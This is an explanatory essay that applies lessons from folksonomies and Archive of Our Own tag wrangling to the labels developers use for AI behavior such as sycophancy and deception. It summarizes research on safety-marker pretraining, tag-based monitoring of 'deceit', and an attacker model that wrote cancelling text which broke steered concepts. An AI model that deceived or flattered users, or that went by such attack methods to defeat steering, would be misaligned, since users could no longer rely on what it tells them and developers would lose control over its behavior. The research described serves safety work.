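# Folksonomy drift and tag wrangling: lessons for the labels used to shape AI behavior

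## Tags, controlled vocabularies and labels for AI behavior

A folksonomy is the vocabulary that results when many users tag items in their own words. Bookmarking services, photo-sharing sites and fan fiction archives have used folksonomies since the early 2000s. Free tagging is quick and easy, but users choose different words for the same thing, use the same word to mean different things, and change their habits over time. Some sites respond with tag wrangling, which is the practice of linking users' free tags to standard ones without altering what users wrote. At Archive of Our Own, a large fan fiction site, volunteers do this work.

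AI developers have a similar naming problem when they sort text, and the conduct of their systems, under words such as "deceptive", "toxic" and "sycophantic" (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy). A behavioral label is a named category of conduct that developers attach to text, output or a rule to shape or judge an AI system. A label vocabulary is the full set of labels in use, with their definitions and relations. The labeler is the person or model that decides whether a label applies. Most lessons from tagging are inferences by analogy when applied to these labels, because the evidence on tags comes from websites and catalogs, not language models.

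### Free tags and fixed lists

Thomas Vander Wal coined "folksonomy" on 24 July 2004. According to his *Folksonomy Coinage and Definition* (2007), Gene Smith had asked a mailing list of information architects whether anyone had a name for the informal classification on sites such as Flickr (photographs) and Del.icio.us (bookmarks). One member suggested "folk classification", and Vander Wal replied with a blend of "folk" and "taxonomy". Smith's blog post of 3 August 2004, preserved in Double-Tongued Dictionary's *folksonomy* entry, also credits Vander Wal with the word.

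Vander Wal used "folksonomy" to mean people tagging things for their own later retrieval, in a setting where others can see the tags. He also held that a folksonomy needs a record of who applied each tag. An earlier service, Bitzi, had collected volunteers' tags but offered no way to tell what a contributor meant by them. On Del.icio.us, a puzzled reader could look up the tagger and see what else that person had filed under the same word. Rafferty (2018) recounts in *Tagging* that later scholars separated the activity of tagging from its product and kept "folksonomy" for the resulting collective vocabulary.

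A controlled vocabulary is a fixed list of approved terms with rules for applying them, such as library subject headings. A searcher who finds the right heading can expect to find everything the library holds on the subject. But the system requires trained staff, people must agree on the rules before anyone can start, and revision is slow. Guy and Tonkin (2006), in *Folksonomies*, quote the information architect Louis Rosenfeld's complaint that such lists become "rigid, stale, and distant from the vernacular of users".

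Free tagging requires no training, and new words enter as soon as people start using them, but it makes searching harder. When Guy and Tonkin sampled roughly three thousand tags from Flickr and Del.icio.us, multilingual spell-checking software failed to recognize 40 percent of the Flickr tags and 28 percent of the Del.icio.us tags as ordinary words. Some were misspellings, while others were run-together compounds or came from languages the software lacked. Guy and Tonkin call their analysis rough, and they did not conclude that sites should clean up every tag. Tags serve a personal collection and a public one at the same time, and a tag that is useless to strangers may be exactly what its author needs. The writer Clay Shirky went further and denied that folksonomies contain synonyms. In his view, someone who tags a page "cinema" means something different from someone who tags it "movies",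 and merging the two tags destroys the difference.

Shirky also proposed conditions, summarized by Rafferty, under which each approach works. Formal schemes suit small collections with stable, clearly defined categories and expert, coordinated users, while free tags suit large collections with fuzzy categories and no central authority. A label vocabulary for AI behavior doesn't fully fit either approach. A developer can train its labelers and give them one rulebook, as a library would, but "deceptive" is no more clearly defined than most of what people tag on the web.

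Vander Wal's distinction between broad and narrow folksonomies carries over fairly directly to AI labeling. In a broad folksonomy, many people tag the same object, so anyone can count how many chose each word. In a narrow one, the system records each tag only once per object, and often only the creator supplies it. Similarly, a developer can measure disagreement about a label only by collecting several independent judgments on each item, no matter how large the dataset is.

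### The vocabulary problem

People seldom choose the same name for the same thing. George Furnas and colleagues (1987), in *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously choose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favored the same term less than 20 percent of the time. This disagreement causes the vocabulary problem, in which a user types a sensible word, the system expects a different one, and the search or command fails.

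In its experiments, the group asked people to describe things and reduced each description to its main word or phrase. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who use word *i* for an object, the chance that two people drawn at random will match is the sum of *p*ᵢ² over all the words. When 48 secretarial and high school students described five basic text-editing operations, such as inserting and deleting, they matched 7 percent of the time. The rate was 18 percent for 24 cooks who indexed 188 recipes as a librarian might. A match rate of 7 percent implies that people used roughly fourteen or more words for a single operation.

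Two less well-known findings are arguably more discouraging. Participants who met the same kind of edit twice used the same verb only 34 percent of the time. Expertise didn't make the vocabulary more uniform either. The eight expert cooks, all of whom taught cooking classes, used 303 different terms for the recipes, while the eight novices used 252.

If no single word is enough, a system can accept many. According to the 1987 paper's introduction, reproduced in Durusau's *Topic Maps and the “Vocabulary Problem”* (2010), simulations and direct tests showed that long lists of aliases raised success rates by a factor of three to five. Tag wrangling applies the same idea. Wranglers choose a canonical tag, the standard form for a group of synonymous tags in search and filters, and link the variants to it.

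These figures describe people naming things freely, whereas a labeler working through an AI developer's dataset usually picks from a list. The figures therefore do not predict how often two labelers will agree that a reply is toxic. They are relevant when someone chooses the words for the list, and when someone later compares lists from different companies. It is reasonable to expect that two laboratories will name the same conduct differently, but the evidence for this comes from how people named recipes and editing commands.

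Different words for one thing are only part of the difficulty. Golder and Huberman, in *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, set out three ways in which the fit between words and things goes wrong:

- **Synonymy** is several words for one meaning. Some users tag a page "television" and others tag it "tv", and a search for either word misses the rest. The searcher has no way of knowing how much is missing.
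- **Multiple meanings**, or polysemy, is one word with several related senses. "Window" can mean the hole in a wall or the pane of glass in it, so a search returns pages the user did not want.
- **Differing levels of generality** arise because people describe the same item more or less specifically. A page that one user tags "perl", after the programming language, another tags "programming". The first tag may be too narrow for some searchers and the second too broad for others.

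Aliases help with synonymy, but not with differences in generality or multiple meanings. For generality, a site can add a metatag, a broader canonical tag whose filter also returns everything under its narrower subtags. For multiple meanings, somebody has to look at the tagged items and split the tag. Behavioral labels could plausibly have all three problems. "Deceptive" could be ambiguous in the same way as "window," with more serious consequences. One labeler might apply it only to false statements, while another includes true statements that a model selected in order to mislead.

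### What developers do with labels

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers train it further on example replies and judgments of its output so that it behaves as they want. Labels are used in both stages and after training.

Conditioning means training a model on text marked with labels so that a label can later steer what it generates. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a simple version with a single label. The developers insert a special marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in passages with an unsafe safety score, amounting to 5 percent of each passage's length. They never insert it in safe text, so the model learns to associate the marker only with unsafe material. When the trained model writes, a search procedure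 compares several possible continuations and steers away from those in which the marker is likely to come next.

Filtering means using a label to decide which text to keep out of the training data or away from users. Someone has to set the threshold for exclusion. *DART* (2026) shows the mechanism in an audit of a partly trained model, though not in a live product. The audit uses a toxicity classifier to score replies from the new model and a baseline, and flags any reply whose score has risen by more than 0.01. A second model then judges whether each flagged reply is really harmful, checking among other things whether it normalizes bias. Together, the two steps confirmed 435 cases, 26.8 percent of the test set. The paper calls these cases "harm drift", which here refers to a change in the model's output rather than in the meaning of "toxic".

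The third use is specification, in which a label appears in a written rule about how a model should behave. An example is "Do not give sycophantic feedback on a user's work." What this rule forbids depends on what "sycophantic" covers, and whoever applies it, human or model, has to get that meaning from a definition, examples or general knowledge of English.

### Three kinds of drift

People often say that a label has "drifted" without saying what changed. Suppose a developer defines "sycophantic" as giving up a correct answer because the user objected. Three different things can happen to that label, and the invented cases below show each one separately.

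Usage drift happens when people change the word they use for the same thing. For example, users who report bad replies switch from "sycophantic" to "glazing". The AI's behavior hasn't changed, but a search for the old word misses the newer reports, so the developer may think the problem has gone away.

Boundary drift is a change in which cases people apply a label to. For example, labelers may keep the word "sycophantic" but begin to apply it to replies that open with unearned praise, even when the model kept its original answer. The number of replies labeled sycophantic then rises even though the model has not changed.

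Norm drift is a change in whether people think the labeled conduct is acceptable, while the word and the cases it covers stay the same. For example, users who once did not mind when a model backed down come to regard it as a serious fault, perhaps because they now ask the model about their medication.

Each kind of drift needs a different repair. For usage drift, linking the new word to the old one is enough, as a tag wrangler would do. For boundary drift, developers have to decide on the definition and then, usually, relabel. With norm drift, the label is still sound, but the rule or penalty attached to it needs to change. Developers who mistake a shift in norms for a shift in boundaries will rewrite a good definition. A partial safeguard is an anchor set, a fixed sample of items that labelers judge again at intervals. If their verdicts change, the labeling has shifted. This check reveals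 little about norm drift, since labelers can go on calling the same replies sycophantic while their opinion of sycophancy reverses.

### Tags have readers, models have weights

Tagging sites can work despite a good deal of drift because the people who read the tags can allow for it. Guy and Tonkin give the example of "dumbledore", a dialect word for a bumblebee that Thomas Hardy used in a poem. By January 2006, a web search for the word returned 1,870,000 results, mostly about J. K. Rowling's wizard. Searching for "moth dumbledore" cut the results to 758, most of them relevant to Hardy. A reader who knew about the new meaning could work around it by adding one word.

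Tags are also easy to reconnect. A wrangler can link a tag to a different canonical tag at any time, and later searches follow the new link. Redrawing a category is harder, even on a website. Golder and Huberman describe a Del.icio.us user who first used a particular tag at about the 2,500th bookmark. If the tag marked a new distinction, the user would have had to reconsider all the earlier bookmarks one by one or accept that a search on the tag would miss any that belonged under it.

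A label used in training has the same problem and a further one, because the model keeps what it learned from the label even after the developer changes it. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which uses the same kind of warning marker as *Safety Pretraining*, the annotations build associations inside the model between the marker and harmful content. Those associations are stored in the model's weights, the numerical values that training sets, and they reflect whatever the labelers counted as harmful at the time. Suppose the developer later decides that frank medical advice about overdoses should no longer count. Neither editing the guidelines nor relabeling the data changes the weights, so the marker keeps its old coverage in the model until the developer retrains it. This is a deduction from how training works, not an experimental result,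 but it is hard to see how it could be otherwise. The model also can't look up who applied a label and what they meant by it, as a Del.icio.us reader could.

The difference is greatest for conditioning. A developer can replace the classifier in an output filter without touching the main model, but a filter that removed text before pretraining has already shaped what the model learned. Similarly, developers can change a rule overnight if the model reads it afresh in its instructions, but not if they trained it into the model. When a vocabulary changes, its maintainers can make a crosswalk, a table that maps each label in one version to labels in another. A crosswalk makes old records usable under the new labels, but it has no effect on a model that learned the old ones.

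## Gathering the terms

A model keeps what it learned from a label, so developers have good reason to choose their terms carefully before training starts. They can collect the words people already use, as a folksonomy does, or write their own list. They can also look inside an existing model for distinctions it makes and turn those into labels. Researchers have worked with all three, but most of the evidence concerns web pages, user requests and subject matter, and very little concerns conduct such as deception.

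### Words people already use

The case for free use starts with an observation about Del.icio.us. In late June 2005, Golder and Huberman retrieved the complete history of every page that appeared on the site's "popular" list over a few days, a total of 212 pages and 19,422 bookmarks. For each page, they tracked every tag's share of all the tags users had applied. The shares fluctuated at first, then flattened, usually after the first 100 or so bookmarks. One page reached its stable pattern at least 100 days before its burst of popularity. Tags could therefore become informative without a huge number of users, and people's private tags could coexist with the common ones without disrupting them.

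Imitation is the simplest explanation. Del.icio.us showed people the tags earlier users had most often given a page, and clicking on one was easier than thinking of a word. Golder and Huberman modeled this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball, each standing for a tag. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another ball of the same color.

Suppose the first draw is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so red's share has risen from 50 to 67 percent, and the next draw is twice as likely to be red as black. A second red draw raises the share to 75 percent, and a black draw after that lowers it to 60 percent. These swings shrink as the urn fills. Once it holds 100 balls, one more draw moves the red share by less than a percentage point, so the share settles. Where it settles depends on the luck of the early draws. A fresh run will settle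 at a different share, and when the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share is equally likely.

Golder and Huberman doubted that imitation alone explained why popular tags kept a steady share. Del.icio.us suggested only a few common tags, yet the shares of less common tags, which it didn't display, held steady too. They proposed that shared background also played a part, since many users had technical interests, knew similar things and so chose similar words. If imitation were the only cause, a popular tag would owe its position largely to luck, and so would any label that a developer copied from it.

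Cattuto, Loreto and Pietronero, in *Collaborative Tagging and Semiotic Dynamics*, developed a more detailed imitation model. They studied which tags appear alongside a given tag, such as "blog", and treated the stream of tags as a text that grows one word at a time. With probability *p*, the next word is new. Otherwise the user copies an earlier word, and the chance of copying the word *x* steps back is proportional to 1/(*x* + *τ*). Users therefore tend to copy recent words, and a larger *τ* weakens this preference. A user is nearly six times as likely to copy the latest word as the one 100 steps back when *τ* is 20, but only about twice as likely when *τ* is 100.

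The model matched the tags that accompanied "blog" with a *p* of about 0.06 and a *τ* of about 100. For "ajax", the name of a set of web programming techniques, the values were 0.03 and 20. Cattuto and colleagues interpret *τ* as a measure of a tag's breadth. People keep using many different tags alongside a broad tag, but soon return to the same few alongside a narrow one. The model reproduced the observed frequencies very closely, but this doesn't prove that people were copying one another, since models with different assumptions can produce the same kind of curve.

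### Taking the suggestions away

Bollen and Halpin (2009), in *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies*, tested imitation experimentally. They asked 300 people to tag 11 lifestyle websites and randomly assigned them to see either seven suggested tags for each site or none. The suggestions were the tags Del.icio.us users had applied most often. Seventy-eight people tagged nothing, and the other 222 applied 7,250 tags.

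Both groups' tagging followed a power law, in which a few tags account for much of the use and many others appear rarely. The two curves had similar slopes, and the group that saw no suggestions fitted the pattern more closely, so suggestions can't be what creates it. Bollen and Halpin concluded that background knowledge influences tagging much more than imitation does.

However, the suggestions did change which tags people used most. When people could see the seven suggested tags, 80.5 percent of those tags ended up among a site's seven most frequent, compared with 51.9 percent when people couldn't see them. Bollen and Halpin also calculated an imitation rate, which discounts the matches that would have happened anyway. It averaged 0.36, meaning that people took up a suggestion roughly one time in three.

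A developer who wants to know what users call a reply that flatters them will probably inflate the count for "sycophantic" if the feedback form already offers that word. The evidence for this effect comes from lifestyle websites, so applying it to AI feedback is an inference, but asking people for their own words before showing them a list is an easy precaution.

### Stable shares without stable meanings

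Stable tag shares are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams*, simulated taggers who picked among five tags at random, without any agreement between them. The five tags' shares still settled at similar levels, because each new tag makes up an ever smaller part of the total.

Wagner and colleagues therefore compared the ranking of tags before and after each batch of new ones, giving most of the weight to the top ten. After 1,250 tags, 90 percent of a sample of heavily tagged Twitter accounts scored at least 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random tagging stayed below about 0.2, because random tags are nearly tied and keep swapping places. Twitter users tag accounts by putting them on named lists, and they rarely see the names that others have chosen, so these results also suggest that people can agree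 without much imitation. Tags settled faster on Del.icio.us and the book site LibraryThing, where people see earlier tags. In simulations, a mix of 70 percent imitation and 30 percent background knowledge produced faster and firmer agreement than either alone.

The ranking test can show that people agree on words, but not that they mean the same thing by them. Suppose 100 people tag one chatbot reply and 40 of them choose "sycophantic". Half of the 40 object to the compliment in the first line, and the other half object that the model abandoned a correct answer. If the next 100 people divide in the same way, the tag's share and rank will stay the same even though the word covers two different complaints.

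Some changes do show up in the counts. Golder and Huberman mention a page on which the tag "ajax" surged after people began to use that name for technologies that previously had none. If taggers had instead extended an old word to new cases, the counts might not have changed, which makes boundary drift easy to miss.

People may also agree less on behavioral labels than on most tags. Golder and Huberman expected people to overlap on tags that state what a page is about or who owns it. They expected less overlap on tags that depend on the tagger, including opinions such as "funny" and "scary". "Deceptive" and "sycophantic" seem closer to opinions than to topics. If so, AI developers can expect less agreement than the stability of tags on web pages suggests.

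### Free tagging by language models

Language models can now do the free tagging. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag the user requests in open post-training datasets without a list to choose from. It produced more than 100,000 distinct tags, many with the same defects as human ones. They included "Information Retrieval", "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve". Some tags were needlessly specific, such as "request for additional information", and others tended to appear together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

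Lu and colleagues cleaned up the tags in four steps:

1. They dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.
2. They put the tags in lowercase, replaced special characters with spaces and reduced words to their stems, which left 7,157.
3. They used a model that represents phrases as points in space, close together when their meanings are similar, and merged close neighbors. This left 6,587.
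4. They searched for tags that almost always occurred together and derived 1,772 rules for fusing them.

The first step removed more than 90 percent of the tags. That does little harm when measuring how varied a dataset is, which was the purpose here, but it could be a serious mistake when building a vocabulary of AI conduct. A behavior that turns up five times in 100,000 conversations may be the one a developer most needs to name. The cut also comes before any merging, so if ten spellings of one uncommon idea each appeared a dozen times, all ten would be removed. Archive of Our Own has a much lower threshold. Wranglers there can generally make a free-form tag canonical once three users have used it.

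Lu and colleagues then checked the cleaned tags. GPT-4 examined 2,000 tagged requests and judged that all the tags fitted in 96.1 percent of them. In another 2,000 cases, it compared several requests with the same tag and judged that the tag kept one meaning in 86.6 percent. By this measure, a tag's meaning still shifted in roughly one case in seven after the cleaning. Three human annotators approved everything by majority vote, but they saw only 40 cases.

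Later systems still tag freely and merge the tags afterward. *TACOS* (2025) clusters the tags and replaces each with a representative of its cluster. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) describes a system that tags in both Chinese and English, merges equivalent tags and has a model group them into broader domains. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts in software code, merges terms more cautiously. A program first groups terms with nearly identical spellings, and a language model then merges only those it identifies with high confidence as full synonyms.

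In *From Tags to Trees*, Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the tags from #InsTag are too coarse. They built a benchmark of 100 samples and scored taggers on whether their tags covered the request, described it correctly and were specific enough. The #InsTag tagger averaged 0.28, and their own averaged 0.79. On correctness alone, the #InsTag tagger scored 0.25, far below the earlier figure of 96.1 percent. The two tests used different samples and judges, and Lu and colleagues had checked ChatGPT's cleaned tags, while the newer test used a smaller model trained to reproduce them. Even so, the gap suggests that passing one quality check is not enough reason to accept a vocabulary.

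Niu and colleagues also measured the effect of using better tags to select training data. Moving from a method with coarse tags to one with finer tags raised a model's average benchmark score from 61.5 to 63.5. Arranging the finer tags in a tree added only another 0.4. In that setting, finding the right terms mattered more than organizing them. But these systems mostly tag what a user wants, and tagging how a model behaved requires a different kind of judgment.

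### A list written in advance

People who tag freely only create terms for things they have noticed, so a developer who worries about rare or future conduct has to name it in advance. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, proposes doing this for pretraining. He builds on an experiment in which Tomasz Korbak and colleagues marked pretraining text as good or bad, and suggests replacing those two labels with many tags, including deceit, power-seeking, criminality, psychopathy and anger.

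Under this proposal, a classifier tags the relevant sentences throughout the pretraining text, and the model learns to produce the tags along with the words. Developers can then block the "deceit" tag during generation, so that the model doesn't begin a passage it would mark as deceitful. They can also monitor the tag's probability before blocking it, to detect when the model was likely to begin such a passage. Some blocks would depend on the setting, since a customer service bot should never produce an angry passage but a fiction writer may want one. Dearnaley would also tag context, because invented details count as hallucination in a high-stakes document but as creativity in a story.

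He acknowledges that somebody has to list the categories and do separate work on each, which assumes that bad conduct divides into a manageable number of kinds. He has seen estimates of the number of emotions alone range from 6 to 90, depending on how finely people split them. He also doubts that the list would hold for systems far more capable than humans, which could invent new kinds of misconduct.

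Yes-or-no tags also impose a sharp boundary on behavior that varies by degree, so a sentence must be tagged as either angry or not, whatever its author felt. Dearnaley suggests intensity bands such as "somewhat", which would help, but labelers would then have several boundaries to argue about instead of one. Revision is also slow because every change to the tags requires more pretraining. He would test changes through fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, and batch them for the next full run.

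In the comments below the post, one reader objected that a model that can't produce bad text also can't explain why something is bad or warn about a danger. Dearnaley replied that the "deceit" tag belongs on a lie, not on an honest report that someone lied. He thought sexual content needed a somewhat different rule that would usually allow brief clinical language. Almost any list of terms therefore needs a separate policy on quotation and discussion for each entry. The definitions can also be enormous. Dearnaley observes that the boundary of "criminality" is as complex as all the world's legal codes combined.

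The proposal is plausible but untested. As Dearnaley notes, Korbak and colleagues chose three simple, well-defined behaviors for which cheap and accurate classifiers already existed. Deceit and power-seeking are much more abstract. But the vocabulary problem is less of a threat to a written list than to free tagging, because the list's author can give labelers a paragraph defining each word.

### Features inside a model

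In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) take their terms from a model's internal activity. They object to short hand-picked lists because developers who train a model on a few labels have to restart the whole training pipeline if they later need to steer it in some other respect. They want a vocabulary broad enough that developers can describe almost any later target as a combination of units the model has already learned.

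Their raw material comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to legal language and another to descriptions of weather. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. The team started with 65,536 features from Google's open model Gemma 3 and reduced them in stages:

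| Stage | What the team did | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Dropped features that were active in too few passages (under 0.001 percent) or too many (over half), or that a reviewing model judged to be of poor quality | 16,261 features |
| Merging near-synonyms | Combined features whose descriptions meant almost the same thing | 4,304 clusters |
| Grouping | Combined related clusters | 1,714 clusters |
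| Selection | Kept the clusters that together best covered the text, with at most 100 active per passage | 844 units |

The 844 units contain 7,208 of the original features, with a median of five per unit. People did little of the sorting, though the researchers inspected 150 features by hand and agreed with the reviewing model about 80 percent of the time. They also had to generate new descriptions because many in the public database were empty or wrong.

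The selection stage deserves the most scrutiny because it kept units that helped cover a large body of educational web pages, whether or not anyone would want to control what those units represent. The procedure doesn't guarantee a unit for deception. If deceptive passages are rare in educational text, the relevant features could easily drop out, much as rare tags do in #InsTag.

Castillo and colleagues then trained a model of about three billion parameters. With each passage, they supplied some of the units that were active in it and some that were not, through a channel separate from the text. In tests on 100 concepts, steering through this channel was about as strong as prompting two open models trained on far more text, although the replies were of lower quality. The steering also held up much better when attackers added text designed to cancel it. A similar-sized model that the team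 had fine-tuned to follow written steering instructions expressed the concepts more strongly but was far easier to attack. An attacker model that learned by trial and error to write cancelling text broke 21 of the fine-tuned model's 47 steered concepts, against 2 of 37 for the model with the separate channel. The concepts came from a general list that includes, for example, terms about electrical circuits, so these results don't show that the 844 units can capture sycophancy.

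An unusual weakness of a vocabulary built this way is that the units come before the words. To measure how much this matters, Castillo and colleagues used example texts to find the pattern of units that sets each concept apart. They then tried to predict that pattern from words alone, by comparing a one-sentence description of the concept with the description of every unit. The cosine similarity between the predicted and real patterns was only 0.03, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction and 0 that they are unrelated. A correction the team had trained on other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41.

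The descriptions did better when used for steering. A judge model scored how clearly each concept came through in the replies, from 0 to 2. Unsteered replies scored about 0.27. At the strongest setting, steering by descriptions alone reached 1.10, adding the correction raised this to 1.14, and working from example texts gave 1.31. The descriptions evidently led to some of the right units, even though the overall pattern was far off. Steering by descriptions alone also produced the least fluent text of the three methods. A unit's description is therefore a reasonable way to find the unit, but poor evidence of everything the unit does.

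The method also doesn't fully escape early commitment. Castillo and colleagues fixed the 844 units before pretraining, so a developer who finds that none of them fits a new concern would have to retrain, just as with a short list. The developer can still choose how to combine the units later. This flexibility requires a lot of computation, since the team estimates that labeling a dataset large enough to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

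### Choosing a source

None of these studies compared the three sources on the same behaviors, so any ranking is a matter of judgment. The hand-written list should come first for rare or serious conduct. A developer with a rule against helping to conceal a crime needs a label for that conduct, even if users have no word for it and it almost never appears in web text. A written list can also define its terms from the start, while tags and model features come without definitions.

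Free use is most valuable as a check on the list. If users keep complaining about something that has no entry, the list has a gap. If they use "manipulative" for cases that the list's definition excludes, labelers are likely to do the same. The tagging studies suggest that a developer can learn this from perhaps a hundred people per item, provided they don't see the list first.

Model features cover a wider range of distinctions than a committee could easily produce. A committee would struggle to think of 844 useful ones, let alone find examples of each in billions of words of text. These features suit steering, where a combination of units can work even if nobody has a good name for it. They are much less suitable for written rules, because the people who apply a rule need a word they understand, and matching units to words is the least reliable part of the method.

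## Merging synonyms and separating meanings

Any list of terms will contain synonyms and terms with more than one meaning. Archive of Our Own (AO3) has published detailed rules for handling both. The rules exist to help readers find stories, so they apply to labels for AI behavior only by analogy. Researchers have also trained classifiers on the archive's tags, which provides some direct evidence.

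### The path of a new tag

AO3's designers wanted a system between a fixed list and free tagging, and AO3 (2012) explained why in a post about whether that system could last. They considered fixed menus like those on the archive FanFiction.net, but these often went out of date. They also considered free tags like those on the blogging site Tumblr, where readers had to search for every variant. They rejected approving each tag before displaying it because wranglers would then decide which words users could see, so AO3 displays whatever the author types.

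AO3 (2026) outlines what happens next:

1. The tag arrives in a "bin", a queue of unsorted tags. Each bin belongs to the wranglers for a particular fandom, meaning the film, book or other work that the story draws on. Wranglers have to go through their bins at least once every two weeks.
2. A wrangler decides whether the tag belongs to one fandom, as "The Force" belongs to *Star Wars*, or names a general concept, such as "planets". General concepts go into a category called "No Fandom", where most need a slower committee review before they can become canonical.
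3. The wrangler makes the tag canonical, links it to another tag or leaves it alone.

The third step has five possible outcomes, which AO3's *Wrangling Guidelines* define by their effect on searches:

| Outcome | When wranglers choose it | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical tag | The concept is useful and has no standard form yet | The tag appears in the filters and in the suggestions that pop up during typing |
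| Synonym | The tag means the same as an existing canonical tag | Clicking it brings up works with the canonical tag or any of its synonyms |
| Subtag | The concept always falls under a broader one | The broader tag's filter includes these works, but the subtag's own filter leaves out works that carry only the broader tag |
| Disambiguated tags | One word has unrelated meanings | Each meaning has its own tag with a qualifier, such as "Hydra (Marvel)" |
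| No link | The tag is rare or personal | A text search still finds the tag, but no filter lists it |

In every case, the author's own wording stays on the story. Price (2019), in *Fandom, Folksonomies and Creativity*, gives the example of an author who tagged a story "i make jokes". Readers still see those words, but clicking them leads to everything under "Jokes".

### The rules and their reasons

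Wranglers normally make a tag for a general concept canonical only after it appears on at least three works by three different users. Tags on bookmarks don't count, and busy fandoms can raise the threshold to five or more. This "rule of three" keeps tags that would help almost nobody out of the filters. According to AO3, the rule also means that if plenty of users tag for a concept, wranglers should consider that it may be useful in a way they haven't noticed. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a canonical tag, and characters from the original work can become canonical on first use.

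The rule counts all uses of a concept together, even when users word it differently. If three users write "troll ancestor", "troll ancestors" and "troll ancestor fic", wranglers can treat these as three uses of one concept. This avoids the fault in #InsTag's cleaning procedure, which deleted rare tags before merging variants.

Wranglers also never make a specific tag a synonym of a general one. The example in AO3's guidelines is "Werewolf Dean Winchester", about a character from the television series *Supernatural*. If wranglers made this tag a synonym of "Werewolves", a reader who filtered for Dean and werewolves would get stories in which he fights werewolves mixed with stories in which he is one, and could not filter for only the latter. Instead, they leave the tag unlinked while it is rare. If it becomes popular, they make it canonical and can place it under "Werewolves".

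Similar wording isn't enough to justify a merge. "Slow Burn" followed by a heart is a synonym of "Slow Burn", because the heart doesn't change the meaning, but "Romance" preceded by a prohibition sign means "No Romance". A developer who strips symbols from labels, as Lu and colleagues did, could merge a tag with its opposite.

Wranglers also consider tags' secondary meanings when deciding whether to merge them. Users put both "Dog Dean" and "Puppy Dean" on stories in which Dean is an animal and on stories in which he is only role-playing. The two tags are ambiguous in the same way, so wranglers merge them. "Cat Harry" can mean that Harry is a cat or a cat-human hybrid, but "Kitten Harry" can also be a nickname, so wranglers keep those tags separate.

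Wranglers avoid making ambiguous tags canonical, because a filter on one mixes unrelated works. If an existing canonical tag becomes ambiguous, they keep it as a metatag and create a separate tag for each meaning. AO3's example is "Seals (Ambiguous)", which has "Seals (Animals)" and "U.S. Navy SEALs" beneath it. Wranglers don't place the ambiguous tag under any other tag. If they put it under "Animals", a reader who filtered for animals would also get works about Navy SEALs.

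To decide how two tags are related, wranglers ask, "Would people looking for thing A always also want results for thing B?" They then ask whether people looking for B might sometimes not want A. If each group would always want the other's results, the tags are candidates for merging. If only the people looking for A would always want B, B may belong under A as a subtag. If neither group would, the tags should usually stay apart.

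Before adding a subtag, wranglers also have to check the whole tree above it, because filtering by a metatag returns works from every level below. A subtag must be a type of the metatag, or appear only on works that contain what the metatag describes. "Veterinarians" can't go under "Animals", since a vet isn't a type of animal and a story about one may not include any animals. When wranglers ignore this rule, a broad tag can return works that have little to do with it, which the guidelines call "concept drift". In machine learning, the term usually refers to change over time, but here it refers to changes in meaning from one level of a tree to the next, which can happen quickly.

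Even experienced wranglers revise their trees. In a 2026 update, AO3 removed "Latino Character" as a subtag of "Hispanic Character". The old arrangement fails the subset test, because a Brazilian character is Latino but not Hispanic in the usual sense. *Fan-Fiction and AO3 Free-Form Tagging Practice* (Bestard Lorigados, 2022) compares snapshots of the tags under "Disability" from 2013 to 2022. Two tags, "Disabilities" and "Disability Issues", began as subtags and later became synonyms of "Disability".

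### A small vocabulary of conduct

Suppose a developer has collected five terms for its models' behavior: sycophancy, flattery, politeness, white lie and deception. Users also keep complaining about "glazing". The AO3 rules can help organize these terms, but the result depends on how the developer defines them.

The developer should deal with "deception" first because the label is ambiguous. In the developer's records, it could mark a reply that misleads the user, a request for help in misleading someone else, or a story in which one character lies to another. Each meaning should have its own label. Old items that nobody has checked can keep the ambiguous label, but it should stay outside the tree.

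From here on, "deception" covers only replies that are meant to give the user a false belief, and a white lie is a false statement meant to spare the user's feelings. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, and flattery means praise that the user's work doesn't deserve. The two-way test then gives these results:

| Terms | Would people seeking the first always want the second? | Would people seeking the second always want the first? | Link |
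|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, "glazing" | Yes, if a sample of complaints confirms it | Yes, on the same condition | Synonyms |
| Sycophancy, flattery | Yes | No | Flattery goes under sycophancy |
| Deception, white lie | Yes | No | White lie goes under deception |
| Flattery, white lie | No | No | None |
| Sycophancy, politeness | No | No | None |

The fourth row is the least obvious because flattery and white lies can overlap, as in false praise for a bad poem. But a hiring assistant that rejects an applicant and falsely blames unusually strong competition has told a white lie without praising anyone. Inflated praise can also be a poor judgment with no intent to mislead. Labelers can apply both labels to a reply that fits both, so overlap alone is no reason to link them.

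Concept drift could easily appear in this vocabulary. Someone might place sycophancy under deception because sycophantic replies often misrepresent the quality of a user's work. Someone else might place "compliment" under flattery because so many complaints about flattery mention compliments. Each change seems reasonable to someone looking at only those two labels. But if flattery is also treated as sycophancy, the two changes together classify every compliment, even a deserved one, as deception.

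If the developer instead uses "sycophantic" only for giving up a correct answer because the user objected, flattery no longer belongs under sycophancy in the tree. The developer therefore has to settle the definitions before linking the labels, and should recheck the links whenever a definition changes.

Julia Bullard, who coined the term "curated folksonomy" for systems like AO3's, studied a fan fiction archive over a long period to learn how people justify such choices. As Price recounts, Bullard examined the volunteers' appeals to "warrant", the evidence that a classifier treats as authoritative. They could appeal to the literature of a field, scientific consensus, users' needs and expectations, or ethical concerns such as avoiding discriminatory language. These often conflicted in ways that were hard to resolve.

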